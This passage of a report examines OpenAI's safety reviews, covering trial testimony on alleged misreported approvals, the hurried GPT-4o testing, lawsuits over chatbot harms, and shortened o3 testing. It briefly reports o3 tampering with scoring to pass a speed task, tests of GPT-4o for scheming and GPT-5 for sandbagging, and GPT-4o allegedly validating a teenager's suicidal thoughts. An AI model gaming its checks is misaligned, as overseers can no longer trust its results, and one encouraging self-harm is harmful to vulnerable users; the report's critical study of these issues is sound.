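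Murati and McCauley were probably describing the same episode, though this is an inference. In both accounts, Altman cited the legal department as his reason for not sending a new model to the DSB, and it would be odd if this had happened twice. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, Murati, Toner and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, documented Altman's conduct before the firing, which would explain how screenshots reached the directors.

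Business Insider reported that McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly cited the legal department as saying GPT-4 Turbo needed no review "before its launch in India", but the deposition excerpt that Heath published doesn't link GPT-4 Turbo to India. In the excerpt, the lawyer asked about a GPT-4 test in India and, three questions later, asked about GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department without mentioning India. Business Insider's reporter most likely merged two answers from a halting video deposition. McCauley may have said something else outside the excerpt, but there is currently no good reason to believe there was a second launch in India.

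Combining the two episodes makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it suggests that Altman lied to get an unreviewed model into India. In the testimony, the allegation about India is that Altman said nothing to the board. The false statement about lawyers concerns a model that the DSB did review, if it was the one Murati described.

### Musk's expert

Musk's lawyers made a similar leap when they questioned David Schizer, a former Columbia Law School dean they had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance. Steven Molo, Musk's lead questioner, asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. According to the Piedmont Exedra, Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

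Schizer's opinion doesn't help to establish what Altman did, because it rests on facts that somebody else has to prove. Part of Molo's premise also conflicts with Murati's evidence, which the same legal team had been relying on. She said she made sure the model was reviewed (again assuming that it was GPT-4 Turbo). Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned $300,000 to $375,000 from the case so far, though experts for any side expect payment.

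His general point holds despite these problems. "What matters is the process issue," he said, according to TechCrunch. If the rules call for a safety review, it has to happen, and a good result doesn't make up for skipping it. That seems right, at least where reviewers exist to catch what the people launching the product would miss, since a company that checks only when it already expects trouble won't learn much from checking.

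Schizer also testified that a chief executive who withholds information about such incidents is "a big problem" for the board. On cross-examination, Microsoft's lawyer attacked Schizer's lack of knowledge about AI. Schizer replied that he didn't need to understand AI to know what a nonprofit's directors are responsible for.

### Altman's answers

Altman took the stand on 12 May. Molo asked him almost at once whether he always told the truth, and Altman said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge, 2026). OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that he also conceded he had not always told the truth in his life. Few honest people could say otherwise, so the concession is very weak evidence of dishonesty.

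Molo then confronted Altman with what former colleagues had said about his honesty. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) lists Murati, Sutskever and Toner among them. Lopatto and Field write that Altman answered mildly and seemed hurt. After more than ten minutes, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wanted to move on from the people who had called him a liar.

Altman testified that the directors told him he was fired for not being consistently candid and refused to explain further. He was completely shocked, and said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with them. Their refusal gives him a real defence, since it is difficult to answer a charge that nobody will specify. Murati also thought the directors had not followed a trustworthy process.

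But it doesn't answer the specific charges that have since come out. The directors had complained that Altman secretly owned OpenAI's startup fund, and Lopatto and Field record his detailed reply that he had held the position temporarily, for tax reasons, and never received any money from it. They record no comparable reply about the three enhancements, the Indian test or the legal department. Molo may never have asked, because Gonzalez Rogers had snapped at Musk's lawyers that morning when they asked to raise AI safety concerns, and had warned them about contempt. The absence of a reply should therefore count only slightly against Altman, but it leaves the testimony of Murati and McCauley without a detailed rebuttal from him.

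### The law firm's review

After Altman's return, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events around his dismissal. OpenAI's new directors relied on the firm's conclusions in May 2024, when Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* that OpenAI's experiment in governing itself had failed.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the two women left, replied in the same magazine. Their central claim, quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024), was that the review had "rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated Mr. Altman’s replacement".

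This claim is narrower than it sounds. WilmerHale could have found that Altman misreported the DSB's approvals and still thought he didn't need to be replaced. Toner wouldn't necessarily disagree about safety. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she denied the directors had acted out of fear of a technological advance, and said they fired Altman because they could no longer believe him. The new directors were answering an accusation about dangerous technology, but their predecessors had mostly accused Altman of dishonesty.

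The reply is some evidence. Lawyers asked to examine the firing presumably heard about the DSB, and the new directors would have taken a considerable risk by misdescribing the findings in print. But outsiders can't assess the conclusion without the evidence behind it. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the firm had not told the public what really happened, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral critic.

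McCauley had doubts about Taylor as well. She testified that he had known Altman for a long time, that Altman had earlier proposed him as a director, and that she worried about his ability to make disinterested decisions. Her testimony is a reason to treat the reply with caution, but it doesn't show that the reply is false.

### What the verdict decided

The jury didn't resolve any of this. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

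Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported that the court counted back from his 2024 lawsuit to set cut-off dates of August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022 for his three claims. The jurors found that any harm to him came before those dates.

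GPT-4 didn't finish training until August 2022, and the disputes over its approvals came later. The jurors could therefore reach their verdict without deciding whether Altman misled the directors, whether Murati was right about the lawyers, or whether anyone had skipped a review. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the lawsuit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. Even if either description is fair, it doesn't change the testimony's value as evidence.

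### How a bypass stays hidden

Toner said in 2024 on The TED AI Show, a podcast, that a board cannot function if it doesn't trust the chief executive who is "your main source of information about the company". She also said the directors could not judge how well OpenAI's safety processes were working.

A chief executive's reports on safety reviews are useful to the board only to the extent that he would say something different if a review had not taken place. Suppose that two of twenty launches skip a required review, and that he always reports that everything is in order. After each report, the chance of a bypass is still one in ten, so the directors have learned nothing. If he admitted one of the two bypasses, they would catch that one, and only one of his nineteen other reports would be false.

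A chief executive who was busy, or who believed whatever his product managers told him, would produce the same twenty reports as a dishonest one. The directors would have no way to tell either of them from one who had really checked.

To do better, the directors needed another source of information, and a different one for each of the three allegations. A false claim of approval is the easiest to catch because a director can ask the DSB for its decisions and compare them with what the chief executive said. Toner did eventually learn that the numbers didn't match.

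The DSB's records would have been less useful in the case of India, because a review that never happened may leave no record. The directors instead needed a list of every place where people were using GPT-4, and Microsoft, which ran Bing, was in the best position to supply one.

A director who noticed the new model's missing approval would have heard a plausible explanation, that the lawyers had said it wasn't necessary. The only way to check was to ask the lawyers. Murati, a senior executive, could easily ask Kwon, who was a colleague. Toner worked at Georgetown University and would first have had to know there was something to ask about.

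The directors could have demanded more information. Nothing in the testimony suggests that anyone stopped them from routinely asking for the DSB's decisions, and Toner admitted that she "was used to the board not being very informed about things", as Robertson and colleagues reported. She blamed Altman, who she thought was not motivated to help the board oversee him. That may be true, but chief executives are often unenthusiastic about oversight, and a board that depends on their help to oversee them is weakly designed.

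More expertise might have helped the directors ask better questions. They had considered adding an AI safety specialist, and the candidates included Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman contributed significantly to a deadlock over the appointment and generally proposed people with a commercial startup background instead. Even a specialist who confirmed that the DSB had approved a model would still have had to judge how reliable the approval was. In her deposition, Toner compared making AI models to alchemy and said that there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety, though she said the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

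The directors eventually got their information from executives who had lost confidence in Altman. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, and others passed on screenshots. People do this only when relations have already broken down, so it is a slow way to learn that somebody has skipped a safety review. The DSB could have sent its decisions straight to the directors from the start. They would then have discovered the false count of GPT-4 enhancements within days, although they would still have needed someone at Microsoft to tell them about India.

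## What happened in the weeks before GPT-4o was launched?

OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in May 2024, under the procedure it had published the previous December. Critics complain that it did so in about a week because its leaders had already picked a launch date. Nobody claims that OpenAI skipped these tests, whereas the Indian test allegedly bypassed safety review.

GPT-4o (short for GPT-4 Omni) accepts text, sound, images and video. OpenAI built it to run ChatGPT, which already had more than a hundred million users.

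The *Washington Post* first reported the story around 12 July 2024, two months after the launch, under the headline *OpenAI Promised to Make its AI Safe* (2024). The *Sun Journal* reprinted the report in full. Three people familiar with the matter criticised the tests and asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. A representative of OpenAI's Preparedness team defended the tests, also anonymously. The only person who spoke for the company by name was its spokesperson, Lindsey Held.

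### A launch date and a party

OpenAI's leaders seem to have set GPT-4o's launch date in response to Google's plans. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported in the Fortune article *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* that OpenAI knew Google would present new AI features at its developer conference on 14 May, and scheduled its own live demonstration for 13 May to draw attention away from them. OpenAI denies this, and told Fortune that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

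OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's conference, and the timing was probably deliberate. If so, even a two-day delay would have lost OpenAI most of what it hoped to gain, so the people asking for more time were making a large request.

The *Post* reported that OpenAI invited employees to a party for the new model at one of its San Francisco offices before testing had begun. One of the three critics complained that the company had planned the party without knowing whether the model was safe to launch, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

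The launch party is the most quoted detail of the episode but one of the less informative ones, because companies book rooms early and can cancel them. The invitations presumably went out before the tests of the final version, not before all testing, since the Preparedness team had already tested an earlier version of GPT-4o and outside testers had been at work since March. It matters more whether anyone could have postponed the launch if the final tests had gone badly.

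### Getting ready for a short week

The Preparedness representative told the *Post* that he had realised in April that the timing would be tight and had spoken to the company's leaders, including Mira Murati.

To save time, his team began "dry runs" of the tests a few weeks before the launch, so that it would have "all systems go the moment we have the model". It booked human evaluators in several cities to be ready when the model arrived, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars by his account. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

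This was sensible preparation, and it makes the week look less careless than the party does. Finding qualified people and agreeing what to ask them takes up much of the time in a human study, and a team can do both before it has the model. A rehearsal should also catch a broken script that would otherwise delay testing by a day.

But nobody can rehearse the analysis of a surprising result. If a model does unexpectedly well on a biology test, evaluators have to find out whether the model is really more capable or the questions were too easy, which may mean running the test again with different people. The warning to the SAG suggests that OpenAI expected to have little time for this. The *Post* did not report how long the group got, which would help show how thorough its review could have been.

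The team also had no control over when its week of testing began, because it had to wait for the developers to hand over the final version. Testing had to end before the launch, so getting the model two weeks earlier would have helped the testers as much as a launch two weeks later.

### The fallback plan

The representative said that in the same April conversations, he and the leaders agreed on a "fallback plan". If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

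So the reviewers did have some influence over what the public got. If the final version had been much better at hacking than the previous one, OpenAI could have put the older version into ChatGPT on the same day, and most users would probably not have noticed.

The plan also made it easier to report bad news. Without it, a tester who found something dangerous just before the launch would have been asking the company to cancel a live webcast, and would have come under heavy pressure to look again and find that things weren't so bad. With an older version ready, the tester would only have been asking the company to use that version instead. Reviewers who can only advise need this sort of arrangement more than most, because executives are more likely to take advice that causes little disruption.

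As the representative described the plan, a bad result would change which version OpenAI launched, but not the launch date of 13 May. Switching versions would work if the danger had appeared during the last stretch of training, but not if both versions shared the problem, for instance because the earlier tests had missed it. OpenAI's rules barred the release of any model that it rated "high" after safeguards, so a clear enough problem in both versions should have stopped the launch. But the representative didn't describe any plan for that case.

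An unclear result would have been harder to deal with. If one biology test looks worrying and another looks fine, the sensible response is to spend another week investigating. The fallback plan was to use the older version instead, which was a reasonable precaution, but someone would first have had to decide within days that an ambiguous result was alarming. Many of the people involved expected the model to pass, so they would have been inclined to decide that it wasn't.

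The tests produced nothing that OpenAI considered alarming before the launch, so no one needed the plan. It is therefore impossible to say whether the leaders would have followed it.

### Sufficient but "squeezed"

In the *Post*'s report, the representative confirmed that the evaluations took place in a single week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but accepted that the timing had been "squeezed" and said "This (was) just not the best way to do it." He described the team's reaction afterwards as "Let's not do it again." Held said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She pointed to extensive internal and external tests, and to some multimedia features that the company had held back to continue its safety work.

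The person responsible for the test admitted that the schedule was bad, and this deserves more weight than his assurance that the results were good, because it goes against his interest. He spoke anonymously, but evidently on the company's side. OpenAI had conceded something similar well before the *Post* published anything. In its safety update of 21 May, eight days after the launch, it promised more testing time before major launches, and Held repeated the commitment in July.

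The *Post* reported that employees expected GPT-4o to pass the tests, but that many were dismayed to see OpenAI treat its new procedure, the Preparedness Framework, as an afterthought at the first big chance to use it. The critics did not say that GPT-4o was dangerous, but they worried that treating the framework this way would become a habit, much as Rosie Campbell worried about the precedent set by the test in India.

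When everyone expects a model to pass its safety tests, that expectation determines how hard anyone looks for problems, but the tests exist mainly for the times when the expectation is wrong. There is some merit to the argument that a quick check is fine in such cases, because a company would waste its time by spending six months confirming that a mildly improved chatbot can't build a weapon. The results described below support that argument for most of the risks.

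Accounts of this week often cite two former employees, who make the critics' account more believable but don't describe a specific failure that week. William Saunders, a research engineer, said on a podcast that safety work done to meet shipping dates was "rushed and not very solid". He had resigned in February 2024, so he was describing earlier launches. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he was complaining about the company over a longer period.

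### Nine days, and a later finding on persuasion

The *Wall Street Journal* wrote about the launch on 27 September 2024, two days after Murati announced that she was leaving OpenAI. According to Slashdot's short summary, *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*, the *Journal* described employees' reports of rushed launches and inadequate safety testing. Four days later, Kahn and colleagues wrote in Fortune that the *Journal* had already reported aspects of the GPT-4o timeline, and that multiple sources had independently confirmed them to Fortune. They didn't specify which aspects.

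*Fortune*'s account is harsher than the *Post*'s. One source familiar with the rollout said the teams had only nine days for their safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. The nine days don't really conflict with the *Post*'s "single week", since they may include time spent preparing the results or cover teams other than Preparedness.

Taken literally, nine 20-hour days add up to 180 hours, about what a person normally works in four and a half weeks, so the amount of work may not have been small. But people sleeping four hours a night make mistakes, and nobody had time to check for them.

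The same source said that the safety teams had pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change. Murati has testified that she sent an earlier model to the Deployment Safety Board to be on the safe side. If both accounts are right, the reviewers had relied on a sympathetic executive to get them time, and in May 2024 she was either unwilling or unable to do so. Her spokesperson disputed the article's account of why she resigned, but Fortune's article includes no reply from her about the deadline.

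*Fortune* also reported that the testing "was not entirely concluded or verified" by the launch, although the safety team's preliminary assessment was that GPT-4o was safe. The Preparedness representative had told the *Post* that a week was enough to complete the tests. These statements could both be roughly true if the team ran every test before the launch on 13 May and was still checking the results afterwards. If not, one of them is wrong, and OpenAI could show which by publishing the dates of the testing.

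The most serious claim concerns persuasion, the model's ability to change what people think or do. According to Fortune's source, a safety researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's own threshold for persuasion, and told colleagues that it might present a "high" risk. OpenAI had rated the risk "medium", and a "high" rating would have barred the release.

OpenAI did not deny that higher ratings existed. It said they came from a methodological flaw in the later tests and did not reflect the model's actual risk. It also said that it had determined GPT-4o was safe to deploy after a "deliberate and empirical safety process", and that hundreds of millions of people had since used it safely.

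This answer could well be right. OpenAI had placed GPT-4o only just above the line between "low" and "medium", so the researcher's result would put the model a whole band higher, and a mistake in the method is a natural explanation for such a jump. But a result that changes that much with the method also suggests that nobody was measuring persuasion very reliably. Fortune's article doesn't explain the flaw, and nobody outside the company can check it without the data.

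Even by OpenAI's account, someone had to work out after the launch whether the model had exceeded the company's own limit. Another month of testing might not have prevented the dispute, but it would have given OpenAI a chance to settle it before the launch.

### What the system card reported

OpenAI published its results in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August 2024, twelve weeks after the launch. The tests under its Preparedness Framework covered the framework's four categories, mostly for text.

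| Category | Method | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 172 hacking exercises in which the model looks for text hidden in deliberately vulnerable systems, with ten attempts at each | Solved 19% of the high-school exercises, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones | Low |
| Biological threats | Experts and novices answer questions about creating a threat, with help from the internet, GPT-4o or a version trained not to refuse; also automated questions on practical know-how | 69% on the automated questions; a chart gives the results for people | Low |
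| Persuasion (text) | Articles and chatbots try to shift people's views on political topics, compared with articles by professional writers | No more persuasive than the human writing overall, but ahead of it in 3 of 12 cases | Medium |
| Persuasion (voice) | Audio clips and conversations try to shift the party preferences of more than 3,800 people, compared with human speakers | 78% of the human effect for clips and 65% for conversations | Low |
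| Model autonomy | Tasks that a model would need to copy itself, improve itself or gather resources, plus coding and machine-learning tasks | 0% in 100 trials of self-replication; 19% of 477 software problems at the first attempt | Low |

The SAG recommended pre-safeguard ratings of "borderline medium" for persuasion and "low" for every other category. OpenAI uses the highest category rating as the overall rating, so GPT-4o was rated "medium". This was within the framework's limit for release, even without safeguards. OpenAI repeated that limit in its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the web page that accompanied the full document.

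The cybersecurity and autonomy results are reassuring even if the testers were in a hurry. In the hacking exercises, the model often started well but then stuck with a strategy that wasn't working. In the autonomy tests, it could finish individual steps, such as logging into a virtual machine, but not the whole task. A score of zero in 100 trials is clearly low even without a month of testing, although testers with more time can sometimes get better performance from a model.

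The biology result is harder to judge from the published document. OpenAI designed the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents, and randomly assigned participants to different kinds of help, which is good practice. But a score of 69 per cent on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting does not seem obviously low, and OpenAI did not state what score would have counted as "medium". The framework's category also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, but the scorecard entry covers only biological ones.

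Persuasion was the only category near a threshold. OpenAI had registered its thresholds before seeing the results, so it is harder to accuse the company of moving them. OpenAI did not mention the higher ratings that it later attributed to a flawed method. Those ratings may have come after August, or OpenAI may have dismissed them by then.

The system card does not show how much of this testing took place in the hurried week. OpenAI wrote that it tested throughout training and development, "including a final sweep before model launch", but it did not give dates for the Preparedness tests or identify the checkpoint used in each. At least the voice study can't have fitted into the week, because OpenAI surveyed people's opinions again one week after they had heard the model. That study must have begun well before the final sweep or finished after the launch. The text results matter more here,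 because text was what OpenAI released in May.

Two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, also tested the model, but only after the text version had launched. METR gave it 86 long tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general research, and found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4. Apollo tested whether the model could scheme against the people overseeing it, and thought it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. Both results support OpenAI's judgment, but they came too late to inform the decision to launch.

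Andrew Strait, of the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, made a more general objection in the *Post*: "We have no meaningful assurances that internal policies are being faithfully followed". A system card partly addresses this concern by making the results public, but it doesn't show outsiders how long the SAG had to review them.

### The months of red-teaming

OpenAI also reported a much longer programme of tests, in which more than 100 outside experts attacked GPT-4o to find its weaknesses from early March to late June 2024. The experts came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them.

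The testing had four phases. In the first, 10 people held single-turn exchanges with early checkpoints that were still in development. In the second, 30 people worked on checkpoints with early safeguards and had some longer conversations. In the third, 65 people tested later checkpoints and release candidates, and in the fourth, 65 people tested the final candidates through ChatGPT's iPhone app. These numbers add up to 170, far more than 100, so some people presumably took part in more than one phase.

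OpenAI later cited this programme as evidence of careful preparation. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a submission to an international reporting scheme, OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the 100 testers "before launching GPT-4o" and that they had access to versions of the model "for several months before deployment". This somewhat overstates the testing done before the launch on 13 May. Testing began in early March, about ten weeks before the launch, and continued for about six weeks after it. In its update of 21 May, OpenAI had counted just over 70 experts. The 2025 statement is accurate only if "deployment" means the later release of the voice features.

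The ten weeks of red-teaming also don't make up for the short week of Preparedness testing, because the two mostly covered different risks. OpenAI asked the outside experts to concentrate on the new risks of a model that listens and speaks, such as imitating a real person's voice without permission or identifying a stranger from a recording. The Preparedness tests measured whether the model could help cause a catastrophe, mainly through text.

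The safety testing did lead to fixes. An early version correctly refused to identify a speaker 83 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the version OpenAI deployed. OpenAI also delayed the voice features for further safety tests, as The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* noted. The text model was enough for a launch, and OpenAI released it on time, the day before Google's conference.

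### The lawsuits

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. Raine had died by suicide that April after discussing it with ChatGPT for months, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in Teen's Suicide* (2025). His parents allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods. They also blame the launch schedule, claiming that Altman brought GPT-4o's launch forward to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

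The family's lawyers expanded the claim in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which has a section headed "The Seven-Day Safety Review That Failed Adam". They allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, cut months of planned evaluation to one week, and launched the model after Altman "personally overruled" staff who wanted more time for red-teaming.

Parts of the complaint go further than the press reports it draws on. The *Post* reported the single week of testing and the complaints from employees, but not that OpenAI had planned months of these tests. Neither the *Post* nor Fortune reported that Altman overruled anyone about GPT-4o, and Fortune's source said it was Murati who refused the extra time. The lawyers may have other evidence, or hope to obtain it from OpenAI, since a complaint only sets out what the plaintiffs intend to prove.

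Other plaintiffs have since made the same allegation. Two legal groups included the one-week claim in complaints they filed in November 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Matthew Bergman, whose Social Media Victims Law Center was one of those groups, said that OpenAI released the model "without the safeguards needed to protect" its users, Fortune (2025) reported. Two filings from June 2026, Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), repeat the charge in nearly the same words and quote the remark about the after-party. That remark comes from one anonymous person who spoke to the *Post*, so these complaints should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence.

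In August 2025, Raine's lawyers said they expected to show that OpenAI's safety team had objected to the release and that Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, "quit over it", according to a press release from Tech Justice Law (2025). Testimony from the safety team would be valuable, but the claim about Sutskever looks weaker. OpenAI announced his departure the day after the launch, but the *Post* reported that he had been absent from the company since Altman's return the previous November.

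OpenAI contests the lawsuits. It has said since 2024 that it didn't cut corners on the schedule and that its own safety process decides when it launches. Its replies to individual cases have focused on later improvements. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, sued over advice from GPT-4o that they say led her to stop her medication. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called it an "incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said she had used a model the company had since discontinued. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, a day after Wan died, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

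The Wan case joins a coordinated group of product liability claims over GPT-4o. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. None of these cases appears to have reached a verdict yet, and no court seems to have decided whether OpenAI's testing was adequate or whether better testing would have saved anyone.

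### Would longer tests have caught these harms?

More time for the Preparedness tests would probably not have prevented the deaths alleged in the lawsuits, because the tests didn't cover that kind of risk. OpenAI tested whether the model could hack, help make a weapon, copy itself or change political opinions, and a chatbot that scores "low" on all of these can still be dangerous for a lonely teenager to talk to.

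The persuasion tests, which sound relevant to the Raine case, measured how far an article, a clip or a conversation moved ordinary adults' political views. Raine's parents describe thousands of chats over about seven months with a boy who was already in distress. Even if the disputed "high" rating was correct, OpenAI couldn't have learned much from it about the risk in a case like his.

OpenAI reported that during early testing, some users wrote to GPT-4o as if they were forming a bond with it, with phrases such as "This is our last day together." It described these cases as apparently benign and said it intended to study emotional reliance further. But emotional reliance was not one of the four categories, so it had no threshold or rating, and the SAG had no score for it that could have delayed the launch.

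A longer review might have helped if OpenAI had used the time to test conversations of several turns. The best evidence that such a test was possible comes from OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5, as described by Edelson PC. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly in 100 per cent of cases when testers made one harmful request at a time, but in only 73.5 per cent when they used conversations of several turns. OpenAI also acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

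The lawyers infer that OpenAI had judged GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single prompts before the launch. That is probably too strong, because the outside red-teamers held longer conversations from their second phase onwards, and self-harm was among their subjects. But a single bad answer found by a red-teamer is only an anecdote, and OpenAI would have found it much harder to ignore a test that the model failed a quarter of the time. OpenAI could have built such a test in 2024. The week that the *Post* described would have had little bearing on that work, because OpenAI had a separate, older division for everyday harms.

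The plaintiffs themselves put most weight on changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, rather than on the test week. They allege that five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced a rule that ChatGPT must refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". They call the problem of long conversations a distraction from this decision. If they are right, ChatGPT behaved roughly as OpenAI had instructed, and testers would have needed the authority to object to the rule as well as the time to observe its effects.

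The lawyers allege that the rushed schedule also forced OpenAI to write contradictory rules. Neither the *Post* nor Fortune reported anything about how OpenAI wrote the rules. OpenAI might also defend the new wording, since a flat refusal may be a poor way to treat someone thinking about suicide, and OpenAI told the model in the same instruction to encourage people to seek support.

Some of the plaintiffs' complaints concern changes after the May 2024 launch, which no test before the launch could have covered. They allege that OpenAI loosened the rules again in February 2025, two months before Raine died, and the company was still updating GPT-4o itself that April.

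Rare harms are hard to find before a launch in any case. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a million, it would harm 200 people among 200 million users, but a trial with 1,000 ordinary users would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including any of them. Testers who play a person in crisis are much more likely to find such harms, if somebody asks them to and lets the conversation run long enough.

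## Were reviews shortened or overridden at later launches?

Eight days after launching GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to allow more time for safety testing before major launches. It doesn't seem to have kept that promise consistently. In October 2024, *Fortune* reported that some employees thought the company had released its next important model, o1, too early. Six months later, the *Financial Times* reported that testers were getting less time than they used to.

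### From months to days

Around 11 April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers for safety testing from months to days, according to the summary in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) attributed the claim to eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that testing took six months for GPT-4 but just days for o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted a current tester who called the change "reckless" and said that this was the time to be more cautious.

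These accounts all retell one newspaper story, so their agreement doesn't make the story more likely to be true. But it draws on eight people, compared with the three who complained to the *Washington Post* about GPT-4o.

The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat exaggerates how much testing time has fallen, because GPT-4's six months included work on making the model safer as well as testing it. OpenAI also launches models far more often now.

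According to TechBriefly, a person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of the model's worrying abilities only after two months, which is the best reason given for longer testing. Testers in 2025 had more practice and would probably have found the same abilities sooner, but they could still be slow to find an ability that no earlier model had.

The sources also complained that OpenAI had mostly not tested its newer models after training them further for misuse, which requires custom data and outside experts. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model, mentioned that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after extra training but gave no such result for any newer model.

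OpenAI replied that there was no standard requirement for this kind of testing, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did. The industry may have no such standard, but OpenAI said in its December 2023 Preparedness Framework that it would test versions trained for misuse. This complaint seems more serious than the one about testing time, because a rushed test still produces a result.

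Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the speed of the reviews to automation. But automation helps less with studies that need human experts, which made up a large part of what the sources said was missing.

### What outside testers said about o3

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April 2025, a few days after the *Financial Times* story. According to OpenAI's system card for the two models, METR, the nonprofit that had also tested GPT-4o, worked on them for 15 days. That is short, but longer than "days" suggests. The newspaper's sources may have been describing other testers.

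METR wrote that it had done the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores (quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models*).

Testers in a hurry may fail to find things that a model can do, so a short test tends to make the model look less capable than it is. It rarely makes a model look more capable. Under OpenAI's rules, a less capable model is easier to launch.

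In those 15 days, METR still found that o3 was more capable than other public models and had exceeded METR's projections from earlier trends. It also caught the model cheating in roughly 1 per cent of task attempts. In one task, which asked o3 to make code run faster, the model successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, for instance by altering the timer. METR did not conclude that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks.

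A former technical employee told the *Financial Times* that testing checkpoints was bad practice. OpenAI responded that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. According to the system card, OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of o3, but METR evaluated the earlier checkpoints. METR had also received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 only a week before its release.

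OpenAI may well be right that the differences were small. But the American and British government institutes that tested o1 before its release warned that an updated version "may yield different findings" (US AISI and UK AISI (2024)). An outsider can check only by repeating the tests on the final model, which takes more time.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviewed the company's own results and found that neither model reached the "high" threshold in any category. It used the revised framework of April 2025, which tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The framework no longer tracked persuasion, the category in which GPT-4o had come closest to the limit.

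Safety review improved in some ways that summer. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called its evaluation of GPT-5 before release "a big step forward". METR used an AI system to check GPT-5's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions that made METR more confident in its results. This extra information made the review better, whether or not METR also had more time.

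### The update that made GPT-4o flattering

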